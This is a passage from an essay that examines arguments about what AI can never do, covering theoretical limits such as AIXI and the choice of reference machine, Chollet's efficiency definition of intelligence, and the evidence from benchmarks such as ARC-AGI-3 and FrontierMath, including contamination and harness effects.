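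People make mistakes in long tasks too, and they manage by checking their work. A language model that writes intermediate steps can do the same, since later tokens can correct earlier ones. The argument is strongest for tasks in which a single mistake is fatal and nobody can detect it in time. In other tasks, success depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, and nothing in the argument implies that developers can't keep reducing it. Models have completed steadily longer tasks since 2023.

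LeCun now puts more weight on his other argument, that language models lack a model of the world. He wants to build systems that learn such a model, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the consequences of actions and to plan. He is confident that machines will eventually match people, so even if his argument is correct, the limit applies only to one way of building them.

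### Meaning from text alone

Bender and Koller's 2020 claim that some things are beyond any model trained only on text rests on an argument in three steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually involves things outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives the expressions but not the things outside language.
3. So nothing in its training allows it to learn the relation between them, which is what meaning is.

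They illustrated this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and studies the patterns in their messages for a long time, without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the two in the other's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

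Bender and Koller's argument predicts a limit on performance, because their octopus gives bad answers, whereas Searle's Chinese room gives perfect ones. But the octopus fails partly because the islanders had never discussed bears. A language model, like a person who has never seen a bear, has to rely on what others have said about bears. Its vast training text includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears, and current chatbots can offer sensible advice about bear attacks.

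The third step depends on the premise that text contains too little information about the world to recover the relation. This is doubtful, because the way people use words reflects how things are related. Someone who knew only the distances between cities could draw a map of them, although she would not know which way was north. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

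William Merrill and colleagues studied the question mathematically in 2021. They showed that a learner who sees only which statements people assert can work out which expressions are equivalent, if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. But if the value depends on context, as with the word "she", the problem can be uncomputable. This is again a worst-case result, and it leaves open how much a learner can recover from actual human text.

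Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on text alone. Many current models also learn from pictures and sound, and some learn from the results of running the code they write. The argument does not cover these systems, even if it holds for the models of 2020.

### Possible and impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky makes nearly the opposite complaint, that language models can learn too much. He holds that children are born with a strong inductive bias towards the kind of grammar human languages have. No known language forms the negative of a sentence by inserting a word after, say, every third word, although the rule is easy to state. The rules of human grammars instead depend on phrases and how they fit together. In a 2023 essay for the New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly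 impossible languages equally easily.

If this is true, it shows that language models are poor theories of how people acquire language, which is Chomsky's main concern. It does not by itself limit what the models can do, since a program that could also learn an impossible language might still speak English well. At most, a learner without the right bias might need more data, and language models do train on far more text than any child hears.

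Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They created a dozen impossible languages by altering about 100 million words of English, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. In some languages, they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence. In a third group, they replaced the ending of certain verbs with a singular or plural marker placed four words or four tokens after the verb. For comparison, they also prepared versions without shuffling or reversal, and one with the marker directly after the verb.

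They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million parameters, on each version, and repeated this with several random starting points. They mainly measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The models learned the unaltered language fastest and had the most difficulty with random shuffling. The differences were much smaller for the markers, but the models still learned the ordinary position more easily than the one that required counting. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the claim that models learn all such languages equally easily is false for GPT-2.

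The linguist Tim Hunter replied that the experiment with the markers does not isolate counting. The marker is next to the verb in the possible language but several words away in the impossible ones. That distance alone could make the impossible languages harder to learn. A fair test would compare a counting rule with a rule based on phrases that puts the marker equally far from the verb.

Later studies extended the test beyond English, with conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 small on 12 languages and found that it mostly learned a real language more easily than its impossible versions. But some impossible versions of one language were easier to learn than some other real languages. They concluded that the model has human-like biases, though weaker than people's. In the same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a wider set of languages and alterations.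 In most cases it learned the real and altered versions equally easily, as Chomsky would expect.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an impossible language. Random shuffling destroys information that any learner would need, so it makes prediction harder, as expected. The interesting cases are languages as regular as English that no human community would speak, and for these the evidence of a human-like preference is weak. All these experiments also used GPT-2, a small model with a design from 2019. They can refute the claim that every language model is indifferent between possible and impossible languages, but failing to find a preference in GPT-2 would not show that other models must lack it.

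### Changing the design

Some authors argue that all neural networks are too limited. Bui maintains that they cannot produce AGI at any scale, because they remain fixed approximators of functions and cannot reorganise their own structure. The same article also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would require. If the argument is right, developers have a reason to build something other than neural networks.

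Extending a limit on one design to all machines requires showing that every alternative has the same defect. The proof about exclusive-or does not show this, because it depends on the perceptron having only one adjustable layer, and a second layer is easy to add. The proofs about transformers likewise depend on the fixed number of layers. These proofs are as rigorous as other results in complexity theory, but developers had begun to let models write intermediate steps before anyone had worked out exactly what the steps add.

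A limit of this kind can still be useful, because it shows the drawbacks of changing the design to avoid it. A transformer that follows the cups by writing down every arrangement needs more passes as the list grows, so the answer takes longer and costs more. A model that abstains when it is unsure leaves more questions unanswered. Engineers can often reduce these drawbacks with a further change. But a birthday that nobody recorded sets the same limit for any design, because the information is missing.

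## Limits derived from formal definitions of intelligence

The proof about exclusive-or starts from an exact description of the perceptron. Proving a limit on intelligence itself, whatever design produces it, would require an equally exact description of intelligence. Several researchers have proposed definitions exact enough to yield theorems, although none is a theory of intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

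Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that definition as a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, but an intelligent agent that noticed a bias would change its guess.

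The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

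An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its program, so one with a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

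Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment and does not have a large weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats them, scores higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score about as well as people, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

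Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable, and revises these probabilities as it observes more. It always takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI, but only because Hutter constructed AIXI to maximise the score.

No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate *K* for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means showing that no shorter program gives the same result, which in general requires solving the halting problem. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. In its version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent could follow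 a table of AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps and then do anything. Such a table exists, as Block's table of conversations does in principle, but there is no general method for filling it in.

A high average over all environments also does not guarantee success in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. A program designed for driving would do much better at that task but worse in almost every other environment.

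### Sequences that defeat a predictor

AIXI makes predictions using a method from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction. The method learns to predict any computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines whether a computer could use another method that is both simple and nearly as powerful.

Legg considered infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that every predictor fails to learn some sequence. The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem. For any predictor, there is a program that runs it to get its next guess and then outputs the opposite symbol, so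 the predictor is wrong every time.

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. A sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue. A programmer can add a rule for alternating sequences, but some other sequence will defeat the improved predictor. Guessing at random does not help much either, because the program generating the sequence can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

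The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If *p* is the predictor and ω the sequence, then

*K*(ω) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p*. Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less. It does not learn ω, so *K*(ω) must be greater than *n*, and therefore

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

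Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate must itself be roughly *n* bits long, and that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough.

Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system there is a value of *n* beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, although such predictors exist. Suppose there were such proofs for some very large *n*. A short program could go through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one for such a predictor, and output that predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the system and the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because any such predictor requires a long one. Legg estimates that for reasonable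 formal systems the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters. He concludes that the development of very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental.

Few sequences met in practice require a complex predictor, because those that do are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* symbols in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps and predicts the next symbol from one whose output matches the symbols so far.

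But this simple predictor is far too slow to use. The first theorem applies again to any predictor that has to answer quickly, because generating the sequence that defeats it takes hardly longer than making the guesses. An opponent with an exact copy of a game-playing program could exploit this in practice. A program that could foresee a person's guesses could defeat that person in the same way, so the theorem does not show that machines are more limited than people.

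### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes *K* by at most a constant number of bits. A constant difference is often harmless when measuring complexity, but in the formula for intelligence each bit doubles or halves a weight.

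Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game, with weights rescaled to add up to 1. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is two bits shorter than the one for the game, so the maze has four times the game's weight. On another machine, it is two bits longer, so the game has four times the maze's weight.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in game | Average if maze program is shorter | Average if maze program is longer |
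|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Agent A is more intelligent according to one machine and agent B according to the other, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if only simple reference machines were compared. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large when the choice of reference machine is unrestricted. For any version of AIXI, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

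AIXI can also perform badly because its reference machine is poorly chosen. Leike and Hutter take any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and choose a machine on which AIXI considers it very likely that breaking the rule once would permanently end all reward. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that breaking it is harmless. When intelligence is measured using this machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

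Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. Requiring that the machine can easily simulate an ordinary one is not enough, because the machine that makes AIXI do nothing needs only ten extra bits to do this if a "tiny reward" means one thousandth. One could also require the ordinary machine to simulate the strange one easily, but then someone has to decide which machine is ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid the decision by looking for a stable average over all universal machines, and found that none exists.

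Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter found that every agent is Pareto optimal, because if two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other for that difference. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. A proof that no computer can score above some value of Υ would therefore establish little about what computers can do, unless somebody could also justify the weights.

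### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition compares the skill a system gains over a range of tasks with its starting knowledge and the experience it needed, and gives more weight to harder generalisations. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and have the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone does not establish intelligence under this definition, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of a task or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

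Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. A trained network that plays one game and no longer learns is a skill program, and the procedure that trained it is the intelligent system.

Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence, at least for computing resources. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their disagreement with Chollet is narrower than it looks, because agents that learn quickly from data score higher on their measure, and Chollet is mainly concerned with knowledge and experience, not brain size.

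They differ more sharply over which tasks to include. Chollet holds that a measure of intelligence needs a definite scope, and that at present researchers can meaningfully assess only tasks relevant to people. To make the comparison fair, he wants tests to assume only what people know from birth, such as that objects still exist when out of sight and that some things pursue goals.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the definition through unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures a system's efficiency by comparing the number of actions it needs to solve a new environment with the number people need. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on such puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude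 for one class of puzzle. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it accounts for the whole intuitive notion.

A definition of intelligence based on efficiency implies a limit. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post that *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes and disputes. Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct and that each observation answers a yes-or-no question about it. No learner can be sure of finding the correct rule with fewer than ten observations, because nine answers can distinguish at most 512 rules. Ten are enough if each question rules out half of the remaining rules. A learner who needs twenty observations can therefore become at most twice as efficient.

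The bound applies to this learner only because the example fixes the possible rules and their probabilities. Nobody knows the best possible efficiency across the whole range of human tasks, or how close people come to it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that there was no a priori reason to regard human efficiency as an upper bound. The bound also restricts only efficiency, so a machine that already learned as efficiently as possible could still become more skilled with more experience.

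### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the choice of tasks into the definition of AGI. An agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution μ, a way of scoring and a budget of time, memory and other resources. It has to meet nine conditions, which include learning new tasks quickly, combining skills and judging its own reliability. The condition for breadth is that, for a task drawn at random from μ,

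Pr[score ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the permitted failure rate.

An agent that passes one task and fails another counts as broad if all the weight is on the task it passes, but not if all the weight is on the task it fails. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and their weights. The same must be true of "no machine will ever be an AGI". Majumdar also applies the argument to people, whose abilities likewise depend on the tasks they have adapted to.

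Raising the maze's weight from 55% to 60% is enough to reverse the ranking of agents A and B. If the maze has weight *w*, A averages 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B averages 0.8 − 0.2*w*, so A is ahead only when *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%. The weights would not affect the ranking if one agent were at least as good as the other at both tasks. They also do not affect a bound on a single task. A guesser who cannot beat 70% on a biased coin cannot do so in any collection of tasks, whatever the coin's weight.

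Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change to the task distribution can stop an agent from qualifying as an AGI. The proof replaces a share η of the tasks with one that the agent fails, but it requires η to be larger than the permitted failure rate δ, so it does not establish the claim. Suppose that an agent may fail 5% of tasks and actually fails 2%. After the replacement it fails 2% + 0.98η, which exceeds 5% only if η is more than about 3.1%. An arbitrarily small change would be enough only if the agent already failed the full 5%.

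Majumdar also derives from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI in this sense. Majumdar infers that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they require it to certify its own generality. However, Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each ends within a fixed time, an examiner can in principle decide whether an agent is an AGI by running it on every task and recording its score.

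When the list is too long to go through, a random sample is usually enough. An agent that fails 2% of all tasks will fail about 20 in a sample of 1,000, typically give or take four or five, so an examiner who sees that result can be confident that the true rate is below 5%. The test is not a proof, and it applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. But an AI system trying to improve itself could use the same test on its successor without needing a method that works for every possible agent.

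Majumdar argues that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors because they leave out the task distribution. A forecaster can correct this by naming a test with a pass mark, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten abilities. Others may think the test is poor, but the prediction will have a definite meaning.

### Whether a compact theory exists

AIXI fits in a few lines of mathematics, but a theory of real intelligence might not be so short. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) asks whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or is a large collection of solutions to special problems. The computer scientist John McCarthy expected a theory like those in physics, and said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project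 coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolution added one by one.

Some of the evidence for simple principles comes from animals. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could produce more intelligence by adding more of the same tissue. If every ability required its own invention, adding tissue should not work, just as no simple change to the first half of a telephone directory produces the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in primates, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses and their relatives, so it may evolve fairly easily once an animal has a nervous system.

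People's uneven abilities, however, suggest that human intelligence is partly specialized. People are excellent at seeing and finding their way, which their ancestors had to do, but poor at long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors didn't need. They often use an older ability to reason about something abstract, for instance by picturing it. Human culture includes general methods, such as the scientific method, which helps with almost any subject, and specialized ones, such as potato farming, which solves one problem. AI research also contains both kinds.

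Mathematics does not settle the question either. Salamon and colleagues note that a universal predictor can be written in 100 lines of code if it may use infinite computing power. That condition matters because, as Legg proved, no simple program that always finishes its calculations can learn to predict every sequence of even moderate complexity. The no-free-lunch theorems show that learning depends on regularities in the world, so a theory of intelligence would partly have to be a theory of those regularities. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

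The success of language models since then is hard to interpret. One fairly simple training method has produced programs that translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, which looks like evidence for simple principles, but those programs have billions of parameters and nobody has a short description of what they do. Perhaps there is a compact theory of learning but not of the programs it produces, much as natural selection can be explained in a page while describing the anatomy of a horse takes a book.

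If intelligence is a collection of special solutions, it may be futile to wait for a theory before deciding what machines can do. Neither Landgrebe and Smith nor their opponents would have a general principle from which to derive an answer. Researchers would have to examine each ability separately, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

Even if intelligence has no compact theory, researchers could still find limits on particular abilities. Medicine has no compact theory of disease, but doctors know that penicillin cannot cure a cold, because it attacks bacterial cell walls and colds are caused by viruses, which have none. Someone who understood one part of intelligence equally well could establish a limit on it without understanding the rest. But if there is a compact theory, it may be worth waiting for, because it could settle at once many questions that researchers now have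 to approach one system at a time.

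## Limits read off from tests and trends

Without a theory of intelligence, most people judge what machines can never do by what machines have failed to do so far. Turing (1950) suspected that people used this reasoning, which he called scientific induction, to draw up lists of things that machines would never do. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

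Turing accepted induction, but he thought the machines people had seen were far too small a sample to support general conclusions about what machines cannot do. He also pointed out that, until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits. He took the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour to mean only that they lack storage, which engineers could add. Anyone who infers a limit from past failures has to assume that future machines will share whatever caused those failures, and without a theory it is hard to know what the cause was.

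Watching a single machine for longer may not help either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

### Two benchmarks that defeated the best models

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had solved completely. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI system at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported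 that the benchmark's creators took such scores as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability.

A score of 0.50% does not mean that the system solved one game in two hundred. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the system used, and squares the result. Later levels also count for more, so the first of five levels is worth only a fifteenth of the game. A system that finishes just the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as the baseline, scores

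1/15 × (1/3)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.7%.

The first level is meant to be easy, though, and random play sometimes gets through it.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%. The test used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its choices. Like the arrangement in March, this harness carries over between moves only what the model chooses to write down, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with March's 0.50%. With another harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%.

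Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize values the electricity that a person's brain uses during a game at less than a tenth of a cent. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is more open-ended.

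FrontierMath Tier 4 had a similar history. It launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. It then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI).

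In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* stated that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% may come from the correction, because a wrong answer key marks right answers wrong. But most of it cannot, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 58%. Scores also rose on the corrected set. GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% on it and Claude Fable 5 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

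Harder tests have already replaced this one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and may spend up to $300 per attempt. Of the five systems tested, only Astra solved any, and it solved two (3%).

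It would be rash to treat the 3% score as a limit on anything except the five systems that took the test, though it invites the same inference as the 0.50% did in March. One reason is that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it has not yet made public. The commentator Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs. These problems are not Bloom's, so the two success rates are not comparable.

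### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith object that rising scores may be weak evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench's programming problems, on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions had been in their training data.

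Memorized solutions raise a model's score, but many of the faulty tests lower it by rejecting correct repairs. The faults affected about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could pass those tests without having seen what they required, the highest score without that knowledge would be about 84%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have had it. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the scores, but it does not show that they were all too high.

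Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses non-public code, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so the gap does not measure contamination alone. They also cite a study in which commercial models guessed the wording of wrong answers that researchers had hidden, and a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect contamination. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

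The same problem probably affects the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles consist of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3's creators suspect that developers trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. While working on one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in the grid into colours, although the colour code was not in its instructions.

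Contamination is a weaker explanation for the scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems used for scoring, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If access to the solutions had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld problems. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what contamination would produce.

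ARC-AGI-3's official scores come from private games that the foundation designed to differ from the public ones, so models should not be able to remember their solutions. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra was trained this way. The objection that a model had already seen the answer hardly applies to a Lean proof of a previously unsolved Erdős conjecture, because there was no answer to leak. The model may still have found most of the ideas in published work.

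Landgrebe and Smith expect that tests with unfamiliar material, which developers cannot train on and testers continually renew, will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training data. This prediction bears on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, though they discuss neither. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to their description, and the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a game with fixed rules is nothing like an open-ended environment. This is fair, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because every test that researchers can score has some fixed rules.

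### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

A failed test shows that a particular system did not do a task with the instructions, tools and time it had. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to do what it is capable of. Better elicitation can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model.

OpenAI described such a case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had tried to explain similar failures by comparing those earlier models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game. OpenAI also examined the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again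 from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

OpenAI ran the same model on the 25 public games under two conditions:

| Condition | Private reasoning | Long histories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | discarded after each move | oldest moves dropped | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | kept | condensed into a summary | 38.3% |

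The model also produced a sixth as much text in the second condition, because it no longer had to work out the rules before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and the two figures do not show how much each setting contributed. They also do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, because the official score of 30.2% for Opus 5 came from the harder private games. But the main finding has outside support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted that settings are fair if they are open to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. The foundation also tested Astra on the private games and found a large gap between a harness that keeps the reasoning and one that does not.

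Some of the help a harness provides comes from the people who built it. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and make the moves, so its failure alone had another cause. It does not show that the model could have found the strategy without help. Someone who claims that "no language model can play this game" has to say whether a model with such a harness counts.

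Tools also affect how many problems a system can solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs of several systems to see how many of the benchmark's easier problems any of them could solve. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem to those that other runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 that no other system did. The title's restriction to "today's models" was sensible, since by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the same tiers.

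Tests can miss an ability because nobody has asked the right question. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie the same distance apart. A mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to produce the same result, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after Astra solved ten well-known open problems, two older models proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat windows. Repeating a result is easier than finding it first, since whoever asks already knows that the problem has a solution within reach. Still, the older models evidently had abilities that no earlier test had revealed.

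A failed test can establish a limit under clearly stated conditions. Suppose a system attempts 68 problems drawn at random from a large collection and solves none. If it could solve a share *p* of the collection, the chance of solving none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>68</sup>, which is less than 5% when *p* is above 4.3%. So the tester can be fairly confident that the system, with that setup and budget, solves less than 4.3% of such problems. The calculation doesn't apply to a larger budget, a better harness or next year's model. It also wouldn't apply to all 652 open Erdős problems, because Bloom chose his 68 partly for their difficulty.

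Failure is stronger evidence of a limit when many people had good reason to make a system succeed and tried very different methods. The evidence is stronger still when someone can explain the failure, as when transformers fail to follow a long list of cup swaps in one pass.

### METR's time horizons

A percentage score cannot rise above 100%, so a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tries to avoid this by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then record how often a model succeeds at each. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

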